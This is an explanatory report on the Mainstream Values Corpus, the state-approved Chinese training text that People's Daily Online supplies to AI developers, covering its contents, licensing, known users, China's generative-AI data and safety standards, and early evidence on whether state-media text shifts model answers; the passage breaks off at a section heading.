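# China's Mainstream Values Corpus: state-approved training text for language models

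## Why does a Communist Party newspaper supply text to AI developers?

The Mainstream Values Corpus (主流价值语料库) is a collection of Chinese text prepared for training language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. People's Daily Online, the web company of the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper, has been building it since 2023 and supplies it to Chinese AI companies. A senior executive there argues that language models can steer public opinion, that their answers sometimes stray from approved values, and that the corpus helps correct them. Chinese academics argue more broadly that China is short of good Chinese-language text and that foreign text carries foreign political views.

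### How a model learns from text

Training starts with pretraining, by far the largest stage. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, a token being a single character or a short run of characters, and each error leads to a small adjustment of the model's internal numbers. *Breaking through "Data Bottleneck" of AI Large Models* (Li Xingteng, Feng Feng and Huang Liqiang, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, often questions paired with good answers, to adjust how it responds. Many also have people rate the model's answers, then train it to favour the kind they preferred.

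Developers need different text at each stage of training. For pretraining, Li Xingteng and colleagues stress breadth, with text from web pages, books, academic papers, news, social media and computer code. For the later stages, they stress quality and examples that agree with human values. A corpus that would have very little effect in pretraining could therefore still have some effect in fine-tuning.

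The choice of training text has political consequences, which Alex Colville illustrates with a thought experiment in *_China_Chatbot_15*, a 2025 newsletter from the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. Anyone who tries to picture an object that has never existed will combine things they have already seen, and a model depends on its training text in much the same way. If that text keeps repeating that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times, the model becomes more likely to repeat the claim as fact. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics raises the same concern in *State media control influences large language models*, a summary of research on countries whose governments shape what people write and preserve online.

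### The newspaper, its web company and its laboratory

*People's Daily* first appeared in June 1948 and became the official organ of the Party's Central Committee the following year. Its publisher still answers directly to the Committee. State Media Monitor's *People's Daily* (August 2026), a profile from a project that classifies state-run media, treats the paper as the place where the Party states its position rather than as a source of reporting on it.

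People's Daily Online (人民网) went live on 1 January 1997. Its shares trade in Shanghai, and the newspaper's publisher is the controlling shareholder. In its company profile, the company calls itself an important resource for the Party in governing the country and puts coverage of Xi Jinping first among its political tasks.

People's Daily Online is also a business, with revenue of 2.075 billion yuan in 2025. About half came from advertising and 15% from data and information services. Another 26% came from what the company calls content technology, which includes checking material for political and legal risk and helping clients keep AI-generated content within the rules. Its customers include media organisations, internet platforms and government bodies. State Media Monitor considers it unusual that the same organisation states the official line and sells the tools for policing it. Approved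 training text fits well with these services, and the company's copyright page has a section for large-model corpora alongside licences for articles and photographs. A commercial motive is therefore plausible, though State Media Monitor's breakdown of the accounts does not list the corpus separately.

The State Key Laboratory of Communication Content Cognition, which the newspaper supervises and the web company hosts, does the technical work. It took its present form in May 2022 as one of the first twenty laboratories in a reorganised national scheme. In a late 2024 issue of the same newsletter, Colville writes that the laboratory researches for the government how AI can strengthen propaganda and censorship, then helps technology companies and state media apply the results. Its products include proofreading software that flags sensitive wording, a platform for monitoring public complaints,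 and a "clean" dataset for AI developers, which Colville does not name. People's Daily Online lists the Mainstream Values Corpus among the laboratory's products, so the two are probably the same dataset, or one developed from the other.

An older, less political reason may be that researchers have long used *People's Daily* as a source of sample text. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so they need large samples with the word boundaries marked. Qu Weiguang's review *A Model for Building Large-Scale, Finely Processed General Corpora* (2024) traces a recent collection of this kind back to an earlier one at Peking University.

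### What "mainstream values" means

In official Chinese usage, "mainstream" refers to what the Party promotes, though the English word suggests whatever most people think. Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese media, explains "mainstream media" as Party-run outlets whose job is to set the public agenda and shape opinion. Colville defines "mainstream values" as the Party's values. *Mainstream Values Dimension System and Computational Model* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes software that sorts news by mainstream values, using categories taken from experts.

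The closest thing to a written definition is the list of core socialist values, which the Party put forward at its 2012 congress. There are twelve:

- for the nation: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony;
- for society: freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law;
- for the individual: patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship.

China's 2023 Interim Measures, the main binding rules for public chatbots, require generative AI services to uphold these values.

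Most of the words could also appear on a Western list, but officials mean something different by them. People's Daily Online, for instance, runs a message board where citizens can write to local leaders, and presents it as an innovation in "whole-process people's democracy". That is the official name for a system in which the Party consults the public and no rival party can replace it.

The official list of twelve abstract nouns is also not much use as training material. To make it usable for computers, *CoreValue* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) expanded it into eight categories and nineteen finer values, each of which a person can uphold or violate, and labelled 6,994 sentences about people's behaviour. Language models were good at judging whether a sentence showed a value being upheld or violated, but much less reliable at identifying which value. Anyone compiling a corpus of "mainstream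 values" has to make these judgements for each text, and the official list leaves them a lot of discretion.

### The official case for a national corpus

Two articles by scholars at state institutions set out the reasoning in some detail. They arrive at similar proposals from different starting points.

Li Dong, who works at the library of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, bases *Thoughts on Building a Chinese AI Corpus with Chinese Characteristics for the New Era* (2024) on the premise that the political stance of a model's answers depends mainly on its training text. Citing a newspaper commentary, he reports that English makes up more than 92.6% of the training text of ChatGPT and similar foreign models, and Chinese less than 0.1%. He argues that Chinese users of such models may come to doubt the worth of their own culture without noticing why, and that young people, drawn in by the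 novelty, may miss the bias. At worst, in his view, ChatGPT becomes an instrument of ideological war and spreads "universal values" and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own.

Li Dong supports the premise with citations but no experiment. His one concrete example is a 2023 police case in Gansu province, where a man used ChatGPT to fabricate news and spread it online. The man did this deliberately, and the share of English in the training text has little bearing on it.

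As a remedy, he proposes a state-led national corpus. Political criteria would be a "hard constraint" on its contents, and compilers of other Chinese corpora could check their material against this corpus. For current affairs, he recommends text from Xuexi Qiangguo, the study app of the Party's propaganda department, and People's Data, a subsidiary of People's Daily Online. He also wants the corpus to be free and open, and eventually to become the standard Chinese training text for developers worldwide.

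Li Xingteng and colleagues first argue that Chinese training text is in short supply. Drawing on a report from Alibaba's research institute, they say there is about eight times as much English text and data as Chinese. Much of the good Chinese material is also unavailable. Companies are often unsure who owns the text they train on and fear legal trouble if they publish it, so each collects its own and doesn't share it. (Li Dong makes the same complaint and names Baidu, Tencent, Zhihu and Alibaba.) Developers therefore fall back on foreign datasets, open-source collections or whatever they can scrape from the web. Li Xingteng and colleagues then argue that a model trained on English text will inevitably be closer to mainstream Western values, so China particularly needs text that carries "Chinese-style values". Such text, they write, would help models understand China and give the country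 the initiative in guiding values.

The shortage and the political worry tend to appear together in this literature, but they call for different remedies. Huanqiu.com, a news site in the People's Daily Online group, quotes Zhao Yanjun of the speech-technology company iFlytek on the "English-style cognitive logic" that models pick up from English data. Zhao's example is a consultation in traditional Chinese medicine, where a model has to interpret complaints like "dampness". Almost any competent Chinese text on the subject would help with that, and a Party newspaper is not an obvious source. If the worry is political, who selects the text matters more than how much of it there is, and the newspaper is an obvious choice to select it. The Mainstream Values Corpus looks like a much better answer to the political worry than to the shortage.

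Li Xingteng and colleagues write that carefully filtering text for quality makes a model's output more neutral and objective, but they also want text that guides values. These aims are compatible only if the Party's values count as neutral. Colville thinks Chinese regulation works this way in practice, with "objectivity" in the rules meaning whatever the Party says is objective. As a possible example from industry, Colville cites a 2024 paper in which DeepSeek's developers described removing "values influenced by regional cultures" from their training text to reduce bias, but mentioned no regional culture other than American.

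Neither article proposes that a newspaper run the national corpus. Li Xingteng and colleagues list four candidates: the National Data Administration on its own, a state information institute working on its behalf, a consortium of regional authorities, or the big telecom operators. In *Building, Sharing and Opening Public AI Corpora*, Wang Xiang, He Dan and Zheng Lei (2026) conclude that local governments' work on public corpora is still exploratory. They identify four kinds of obstacle: officials do not understand the task, do not want to do it, lack the ability, or do not dare. People's Daily Online had the archive, the editors and the political standing to go ahead without waiting for local officials.

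The company's own executives put values first. Tang Weihong, who heads its research institute, said in *People's Daily* (2026) in January that large models are a new gateway for online traffic and can guide opinion and shape how people think. Tang named "value deviation" and fabricated information as the risks, and said the corpus has a corrective effect on the models that use it, but gave no measurements. On the same page, Yuan Lei, the head of research and development, spoke more about supply and about connecting organisations that need data with those that have it. The company returned to the theme in November in a speech titled *Doing "Invisible Communication" Well in the Intelligent Age* (2026), which the speaker opened by saying that more and more people ask AI when in doubt. That is a serious problem for an organisation whose job is to put the Party's position in front of readers,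 because people who ask a chatbot may never open the newspaper.

### The Chinese Internet Basic Corpus

The Mainstream Values Corpus is easy to confuse with the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus (中文互联网基础语料), a separate approved dataset from the Cybersecurity Association of China. A committee of the association announced the first release on 20 December 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Chinese Basic AI Corpus*. That release held about 50 billion tokens in 100 million items, and developers could download it after registering and proving their identity.

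The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens* attributes the release to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator with which public chatbots must register. The mistake is understandable, because the association that released the dataset works under the CAC's guidance. Meta pretrained its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens, forty times as many as the dataset contains, and the dataset is about a third of one percent the size of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V3. The article judges the dataset too small to produce a capable large model by itself, but usable as part of a model's training data or for adjusting a model's values.

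Version 4.0 came out on 15 September 2026 at a cybersecurity event in Jinan. IT Home's *Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0 Released* (2026) gives its size as 120 GB and lists the partners as the national internet emergency centre and companies including Baidu, iFlytek and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. Access still requires registration and authentication. The corpus has not obviously grown. A Chinese character normally takes three bytes to store, so 120 GB is at most about 40 billion characters, the same order of magnitude as the first release. Toolnavs' *Chinese Internet corpus resource platform open source data*, a software directory entry and not a strong source, also gives about 120 GB for version 2.0. IT Home says 4.0 draws on a new batch of data, so each version may add to the earlier ones rather than replace them.

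Despite the similar names, version 4.0 of the association's corpus is unrelated to CCI4.0, a dataset distributed by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute. According to BAAI's *CCI4.0-M2 v1 Dataset Documentation*, CCI4.0 contains 5.2 terabytes of Chinese web pages and 22 terabytes of English ones. The Chinese pages alone are more than forty times the size of the association's latest release.

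## What is in the corpus, and on what terms can developers use it?

The Mainstream Values Corpus seems to have come onto the market in or around 2024, more gradually than the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, which had a dated first release and a way to download it. In its 2024 annual report, People's Daily Online (2025) described continuing work on the corpus and listed it among the AI products that had been well received, but mentioned no launch event. In its social responsibility report, People's Daily Online (2025) added that the corpus had made the All-China Journalists Association's 2024 list of outstanding media technology. The icons in the corpus section of the company's copyright page are in a folder dated November 2024, so the company was probably advertising corpora to AI developers by the end of that year.

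### Contents

Tang Weihong, the head of the company's research institute, gave the fullest description of the corpus in the speech that *People's Daily* printed in January 2026. It contains basic texts, image-text pairs, question-answer pairs, factual material and "risk-control" material. Tang gave no totals for the factual and risk-control parts. The other three had all grown since the annual report.

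| Material | Annual report for 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic texts | over 30 million | over 32 million |
| Question-and-answer pairs | 200,000 | 320,000 |
| Image-text pairs | over 2 million | 5 million |

The stock of basic texts grew by only about 7%, while question-and-answer pairs grew by 60% and image-text pairs more than doubled. The company had probably put most of its usable archive into the corpus by early 2025 and has since concentrated on material that takes more work to produce.

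The question-and-answer pairs take the most work. According to Tang, people write the answers, concentrating on subjects that language models handle badly. Editors then put them through three reviews and three rounds of proofreading, the standard routine in Chinese publishing. Adding 120,000 pairs in about a year means completing nearly 500 every working day, a big editorial job even for a company with about 3,000 employees.

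Tang did not explain the factual and risk-control material. The factual material presumably helps developers correct false claims. The company calls its political and legal screening "risk control", so the risk-control material may well consist of examples a model should learn to recognise and avoid.

Yuan Lei, the head of research and development, said on the same page that the corpus draws on the content of the Party's newspaper and website and on important Party and state documents. Staff sample, gather and label this material and adapt it to particular uses. They also use a system the company's laboratory built to test whether a model's output is safe, which here includes politically safe.

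The newspaper *People's Daily* can't be the main source of the basic texts, because it would have had to publish more than 1,100 articles a day since its first issue in 1948 to reach 32 million. Its website, which has branches across mainland China, is a more likely source. It would have needed to publish or repost about 3,000 items a day since 1997. Unless Yuan was including other Party newspapers, most of the corpus is probably ordinary web news, with the newspaper's editorials making up a small part.

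The basic texts can only be a small part of a large model's pretraining data, unless the developer repeats them many times. To supply even 1% of DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, they would have to average about 4,600 tokens each, several times the length of a typical news story. The 320,000 question-and-answer pairs could matter more, because developers often fine-tune on sets no larger than that.

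### Licences and free access

The copyright page offers three products for large models, with link addresses ending in *zhuliu* (mainstream), *jichu* (basic) and *moxing* (model). *Zhuliu* is presumably the Mainstream Values Corpus, or the more carefully edited part of it, and *jichu* the basic texts. *Moxing* is less clear, and could be a finished model or data for training or testing one.

A notice at the foot of the page forbids any use without written authorisation. It applies to the whole site, including articles and photographs, so it doesn't show what a licence for the corpus would allow. Unlike an ordinary reprint licence, a licence for training text has to specify whether the developer may publish a model trained on the text, and whether the developer must withdraw that model when the licence expires. The page covers neither point and lists no prices.

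The Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, by contrast, requires only registration and an identity check. That difference matters most to a university laboratory or a small company, which may have neither the money nor the contacts to negotiate with a Party newspaper. Licensing lets People's Daily Online charge for the text, know who holds it and refuse anyone it dislikes.

The two systems overlap. In the annual report, the company wrote that its corpus had joined a platform for Chinese internet corpora, which belongs to the national internet emergency centre and the association behind the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus. Joining makes the Mainstream Values Corpus easier to find, but the company did not explain whether users can download it there or must still apply for a licence.

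Some of the text may become easier to get. In the January speech, Yuan announced a Corpus Community where members can produce and share training data. The company promised to open up part of the basic texts, covering mainstream values, mainstream culture and facts from the news. It also promised free use of a demonstration version of its tools for producing training data, but Yuan did not say whether the texts would be free. The company also offers to build custom datasets for organisations and to review data they already have.

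The Community now has a public address. People's Daily Online added a link to it in the AI menu at the top of its site sometime between June and late November 2026.

### Known users

The annual report for 2024 mentions successful trials at several leading model developers. By January 2026, Tang was claiming that more than ten mainstream models had "connected" to the corpus. Neither account names the developers or models, and "connected" could mean several things. A developer might pretrain on the basic texts, fine-tune on the questions and answers, test a model with those questions, or let a finished model look things up in the corpus. Some or all of the connected models may therefore have been tested with the corpus but not trained on it.

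Most of the corpus's named users are the company's own products. The company built its People's Smart Media model (人民智媒大模型) on the corpus and offers it to media organisations, government bodies, schools and the tourism industry. Tang's examples of the company's AI services included a writing assistant used by several central ministries and a counselling model on the national education platform. The annual report also lists Diting, a model that summarises public controversies and suggests how to handle them.

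The clearest outside user is Kingsoft, a Chinese software group. In June 2026, *People's Daily* reported that one of its technology companies and Kingsoft's cloud and office-software businesses had jointly launched an AI machine for government offices. The machine helps officials write, proofread and lay out documents, using Kingsoft's government model and the "People's Daily mainstream values corpus", presumably the same collection. But Kingsoft is a partner in the product, and the announcement doesn't show that it bought a licence to train its models on the corpus.

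Some uses of the corpus don't require training a new model on it. The Kingsoft machine may use the corpus mainly as a reference for checking official wording. A video subsidiary of People's Daily Online runs a trading platform for digital media, and its general manager told the forum reported in January that the platform relies on the corpus and a compliance system to check that material is safe and lawful.

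The company's accounts suggest that corpus sales were still small in 2024. It presents the corpus as a core strength of its content technology business, which took in 546 million yuan that year, 1.4% more than the year before. That is an increase of about 7.5 million yuan, so corpus sales can't have grown by much more than that unless other sales in the business fell. The company's five largest customers together accounted for 6% of its total sales, which also rules out a single huge contract with an AI developer. The company seems to expect the market to grow, because in 2024 it invested in Shanghai Kupasi Technology (上海库帕思科技), which specialises in AI training data.

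### The corpus alliance

People's Daily Online also works through the Mainstream Values Corpus Ecosystem Alliance (主流价值语料生态联盟). The alliance was active by June 2026, when People's Daily Online reported on a working meeting. The report called training text the "fuel" of large models and described its safety, quality, quantity and range of uses as important.

The alliance's most concrete product so far is a platform for media organisations that want to turn their archives into training data. People's Daily Online unveiled it at a media forum in Wuhan that month. The announcement names two alliance members, iFlytek and Tongfang CNKI, which runs China's main database of academic papers. They supply tools for cleaning and labelling text and preparing it for training.

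China Telecom's cloud business provides the computing power, and Peking University and other institutions are helping to develop standards. Jinghua Misuan, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University, contributes technology for computing on data while it stays encrypted. These partners may also belong to the alliance, since the company credits the platform to the alliance as a whole.

The encryption could let customers process a newspaper's archive without ever seeing the text in readable form. The newspaper could then sell the use of its archive without losing control over who copies it. That would make other media groups more willing to take part, and the supply of approved text could grow well beyond what People's Daily Online holds.

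iFlytek's membership is interesting because it develops language models of its own. It is an obvious candidate for one of Tang's ten or more connected models. The announcement only describes iFlytek as a supplier of tools, though, so its membership is weak evidence that it trains on the corpus.

### People's Source

On 3 December 2026, People's Daily Online launched a related service in Beijing called People's Source (人民信源). The company introduced it by asking where AI answers come from, whether anyone can verify them, and how to make authoritative information machine-readable and get models to rely on it. People's Daily Online's launch speech, *Putting Authoritative Sources into Every "AI Answer"* (2026), announced a partner programme and the opening of a service platform.

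The title of the speech suggests that People's Source supplies text to a model when a user asks a question, a method engineers call retrieval. A search program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then uses those passages to write its answer and can link to them. Retrieval does not change the model's internal numbers.

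Claims learned in training are much harder to trace than retrieved ones, because training happens months before anyone asks a question and the model usually can't identify which article a claim came from. If a ministry changes a pension rule, a chatbot using retrieval can give the new rule as soon as its search program finds the announcement, while a model relying on its training may repeat the old one until its developer trains it again. The same applies when the Party changes its line on a subject. The publisher can edit or delete an article in a retrieval collection, but can't remove what a model has already learned from it.

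Retrieval also works with a model that someone else has trained, so People's Daily Online could influence a chatbot's answers without any say in its training data. A chatbot that cites its sources may also send some readers back to the newspaper, which would partly address the company's worry about people asking AI instead of reading the news.

Retrieval is limited because it affects only the questions that trigger a search. If a user asks for a short story or advice about a family quarrel, the chatbot may answer entirely from what the model learned in training. Even when the chatbot searches, the approved article has to rank above the alternatives, and the model can still misread it. A developer can also turn retrieval off quickly. Retrieval and training are therefore complementary for a publisher that wants its values in every answer, which may be why People's Daily Online now sells both.

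### What the company has not disclosed

The published totals are for texts and pairs, not characters or tokens. Neither the January speeches nor the company's review of 2024 gives the dates the texts cover, the share from each source or the rules for excluding texts. The social responsibility report includes a commitment to produce new material continuously but no timetable for releasing it.

If the corpus includes articles from the early decades of *People's Daily*, the rules for leaving texts out would be especially revealing. The newspaper enthusiastically supported the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution, which the Party later judged to be grave mistakes. Anyone who wants a model to reflect the Party's present values would have to remove those articles, label them as history or outweigh them with later ones.

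Tang and Yuan did not name any licensed developers or describe any contracts. They also did not say at which stage of training the connected models use the corpus, so even a full list of customers would not show how much it influences those models.

Outsiders would learn the most from the question-and-answer pairs, because these would show which subjects the company thinks models get wrong and the exact answers it wants instead. Yuan's offer to open part of the corpus covered only the basic texts.

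## What do China's rules require of training data, and does the corpus meet them?

None of China's main rules on generative AI requires developers to use the Mainstream Values Corpus or gives those who do a lighter inspection. The corpus can make some requirements easier to meet, because it comes with a contract and mostly contains text that a censor is unlikely to object to. But developers also need other text, which requires its own permissions and checks, and they have to test the finished model's answers whatever text it was trained on.

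### The Interim Measures

The main binding rules are the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. According to the official Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued them on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company or university builds only for its own use.

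Article 4 requires providers and users of these services to uphold core socialist values. It bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or spreads false and harmful information. Its only reference to training data is a requirement that developers try to prevent discrimination when they select it. The article doesn't require them to train on text that expresses the official values. A developer could try to comply by filtering the training data, fine-tuning the model or blocking certain answers.

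The duties on training data are in Article 7. Developers must use data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take effective measures to improve the data's quality and its "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity".

Article 6 promises state support for public training-data platforms and for opening up public data. It also encourages the use of "safe and reliable" data resources, but it places no duty on developers. People's Daily Online would almost certainly describe its corpus as safe and reliable. Public data has been slow to open up, partly because of the rules themselves. Wang Xiang and colleagues attribute local officials' fear of sharing data to security risks and compliance worries.

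More recent state support has focused on data for particular industries instead. The Chinese government's *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), finalized in June, aims to make more of this data available and improve its quality. The April draft gave special emphasis to robots and other systems that act in the physical world, for which a newspaper archive is little help.

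Article 17 requires services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. In practice, a company must file its model with the CAC before offering it to the public, as Colville, Yang and colleagues explain in *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report. The company submits its guidelines for labelling and vetting data, its test questions and a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. CAC staff reportedly also run their own extensive tests. Even so, the number of approved models rose by 34% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025.

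Under Article 19, inspectors can also require a provider to explain where its training data came from. Penalties mostly come from other laws. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can suspend the service in serious cases, which is probably a bigger threat to a chatbot company than a fine.

### Which standards are in force

The Interim Measures contain no thresholds or sample sizes. TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, first published those in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document that companies were to follow when preparing the assessment report for their filing.

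The State Administration for Market Regulation later published a national standard with the same title, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), called the service standard below. Its companion is *Security Specification for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training and Fine-tuning Data* (2025), called the data standard. English-language readers may know the data standard only from the State Administration for Market Regulation's draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024).

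| Text | Published | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TC260 technical document | February 2024 | Service standard now covers the same ground |
| Draft data standard | April 2024 | Replaced by the final version |
| Service standard (GB/T 45654) | April 2025 | In force since 1 November 2025 |
| Data standard (GB/T 45652) | April 2025 | In force since 1 November 2025 |

The final data standard is stricter than the draft. It adds a rule against sources with more than 5% illegal content, which the technical document already had. The draft called for "multiple" sources of each type of data, while the final version requires at least two, each supplying at least 1%. Several spot checks grew from 100 samples to 1,000. The final version also requires developers who use foreign data to combine it with a "reasonable proportion" of domestic data in the same batch, though it gives no figure.

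The technical document barred developers from training on information that China's internet controls block. The later service standard has no such ban in its section on training data, although its filtering rules would remove much of the same material.

The "T" in "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, and Colville describes TC260's rules as non-binding. But the service standard explicitly supports the filing process, so a developer who ignored it would have to persuade the CAC some other way. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, considers it unclear whether the stricter parts are enforceable when Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

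### The 5% rule and the list of risks

A developer must sample each source before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer can't use that source. A source can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open-source dataset.

The phrase "illegal and unhealthy" mainly refers to 29 risks in an appendix to the service standard: eight violations of core socialist values, nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations and seven violations of other people's rights. The first group includes subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism, pornography and false information. Two more risks, inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine, bring the total for model outputs to 31.

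Copyright infringement is one of the 29 risks, so a politically harmless web forum could still fail the 5% test if its members post pirated novels.

According to Colville, the limit is 5% rather than zero because varied sources make a model sharper. Meeting the limit only allows the developer to collect from the source. The developer must still filter all the data to remove illegal content, using methods such as keyword searches, automatic classifiers and manual checks.

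The standards require all the data to be filtered, but the final test allows some risky items to remain. Assessors check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the filtered data by hand, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. They also run software over at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

### An example: one licence and one web forum

Suppose a company building a public Chinese chatbot licenses the 32 million basic texts in the Mainstream Values Corpus and scrapes 50 million posts from a web forum. Both sources go through the 5% test and the filter, but each needs different paperwork.

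| | Licensed corpus | Scraped forum |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Contract with the publisher | No scraping where the site forbids it, for instance in its instructions to web crawlers |
| Records | Names of the dataset and publisher; the publisher's commitments on source, quality and safety, with evidence; the company's review of them | Web address and time of collection |
| Label on each item | Names of the dataset and publisher | Web address of the post or its page |
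| Personal information | Legal basis for using details about people in the texts | Legal basis for using details about members and anyone they discuss |
| Copyright | Check that the licence covers articles reposted from other outlets | Identify and remove infringing posts |

The company first samples 1,000 posts from the forum, a number it chooses itself because the standards don't set a sample size for this step. The forum passes if 30 of the posts (3%) are illegal, but the company can't use it if 60 are. Near the limit, the result depends partly on chance. A forum where 4.5% of posts are illegal would fail about one time in five at this sample size, and the company could be tempted to draw another sample.

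The company also has to check a sample of the newspaper's text, which should pass easily. Even if the publisher is respectable, the company can't use the corpus unless the publisher makes commitments about the text's source, quality and safety.

A crude keyword filter could catch official text, because an article condemning a separatist movement contains many of the same names and slogans as one promoting it. The data standard therefore requires a list of ambiguous expressions and a text classifier in addition to the keywords.

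An assessor then takes at least 1,000 of the scraped items and checks that each has a collection record. The assessor takes 100 of those and checks whether anyone had forbidden their collection. For purchased data, the assessor checks at least a tenth of the transactions for the contract, the supplier's commitments and evidence that the company examined them.

The final test covers both sources together. If 4.5% of the forum posts and none of the newspaper texts were illegal, about 2.7% of the unfiltered collection would be illegal. That would probably pass the manual check but fail the software check, assuming the software worked well. To get the combined figure down to 2%, the company's filter would need to remove at least 28% of the illegal posts, or more than half if there were no newspaper texts.

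The corpus thus helps by diluting worse material, but the effect shrinks as the training data grows and would be negligible for a very large model.

### Can the corpus make a model compliant?

A developer couldn't comply by training on the corpus alone, because the data standard requires at least two sources for every type of data. All text in one language counts as one type, so the developer needs another source of Chinese text. A developer that uses the corpus's image-text pairs needs another source of images too.

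The 1% minimum could cause trouble for a developer who uses the corpus in a large model. If the basic texts average 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, they total about 32 billion tokens. They would make up at least 1% of the model's Chinese text only if that text totaled 3.2 trillion tokens or less. But the minimum is hard to take literally, since it would limit developers to 100 sources of each type, and a normal web crawl covers far more domains than that. The testing instructions mention it under open-source datasets, so the drafters may have intended something narrower.

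The licence may settle the copyright question for the corpus, if People's Daily Online has the right to license the articles it reposts from other outlets, but it doesn't cover the rest of a developer's training data. Li Mingxuan (2025), in *On Fair Use of Training Data for Large Language Models*, argues that developers can't solve the copyright problem by buying licences, because there are too many rights holders and their data is hard to trace once a developer has used it, and would allow fair use for training instead.

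Lin Tao (2025) studies what limits the supply of AI training data in China and proposes a copyright exemption and a principle of "lenient entry, strict exit", meaning looser rules for training data and tighter ones for model output. Either reform would give developers less reason to pay for text with clear rights, which is one of the corpus's selling points. They might still want the corpus for its political reliability.

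The other obstacle is that the service standard requires a separate test of the model's answers. The developer prepares at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Assessors put at least 1,000 of these to the model for manual review and at least 1,000 for review by software, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable in each review. Clean training data doesn't count toward the result. A model trained on the corpus could still fail, because it can combine harmless facts into a forbidden answer and may have learned something unwelcome from its other sources.

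To pass, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a second set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse every political question. The model has to be able to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

The corpus is probably most useful for compliance here, because the publisher's editors have already approved the answers in its question-and-answer pairs. The standards don't show whether training on these pairs changes a model's answers enough to matter, which would have to be tested.

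### Does any rule reward using it?

Neither the Interim Measures nor the TC260 standards name the corpus. The data standard recommends that developers choose fine-tuning data for specialised fields that is certified by the industry or a recognised third party. This is the closest the standard comes to rewarding use of the corpus, but assessors treat the recommendation as optional, and the corpus's place on a journalists' association list of media technology is unlikely to count as certification.

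The same standard does require that data used to align a model through fine-tuning conform to "human values" or ethics. This wording is broader than "core socialist values", and a developer could satisfy it with examples from many suppliers.

China's newer rules on AI companions go further. Article 11 requires the training data itself to comply with core socialist values, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Providers must also cover their handling of training data in a safety assessment. The rules have applied since 15 July 2026 to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude ordinary question-answering, office assistants and education services without such interaction, so most of the corpus's known uses probably fall outside them.

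An earlier draft would have helped People's Daily Online more, because it called for datasets that also reflected "excellent traditional Chinese culture". Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* pointed out that this would be hard to put into practice. Developers would have had to add text about traditional culture, not just remove what was banned. The final Article 11, in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), omits the clause on culture. Among other things, it requires developers to use lawful sources, clean and label the data, make it more varied and inspect it regularly. The data must still conform to core socialist values, but developers can achieve that by filtering.

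Using the corpus might still make a good impression on officials. The national internet emergency centre helped draft both 2025 standards and partly owns the platform that the Mainstream Values Corpus has joined. But this doesn't show that the CAC favours the corpus's users, and the CAC doesn't publish its exact criteria for approving a model.

### What counts as "accurate" and "objective"?

Article 7's call for accurate and objective data could be ordinary quality control. A medical model needs correct dosages, for example, and a translation model needs faithful translations. The service standard gives this reading some support. It separates the labelling that teaches a model to perform tasks from the labelling that makes its answers safe. It calls for accuracy and objectivity in the first kind and covers political risks under the second.

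Colville and colleagues interpret the words as limiting training data and answers to what the Party considers accurate. Their best evidence is a set of sample test questions that TC260 appears to have written. One, listed under separatism, is about using social media to promote democratisation in Taiwan. Another, listed under subversion, is about when the concept of human rights can be justified as a tool for destabilising a country.

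The questions test how a model responds and don't define accurate training data, so they are indirect evidence. The service standard provides stronger evidence because it calls for answers that agree with "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". That wording leaves room for an official view to determine what counts as accurate where science doesn't settle the matter. The standard also lists false information among the violations of core socialist values.

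Both readings are probably right for different subjects. An inspector has little reason to apply a political test to a chemistry dataset but would probably apply one to a dataset on Xinjiang. If "objective" means agreement with the Party, the newspaper archive in the Mainstream Values Corpus meets the requirement, except for old articles that take positions the Party has since abandoned. Under the word's ordinary meaning, one party's archive is a poor source on political disputes unless the developer adds other accounts.

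## Does training on state media text change what a model says?

Extra training on Chinese state media can make a small model's answers about Chinese politics more favourable to the government. The evidence for the Mainstream Values Corpus itself is indirect, because none of the studies below used it and Tang gave no measurements for the claim that the corpus corrects models.

The best of that evidence is a *Nature* paper by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), which is the study summarized by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. They measured how much state text is already in open training data, trained a model on additional state text, and looked for similar effects in commercial chatbots.

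### State text on the open web

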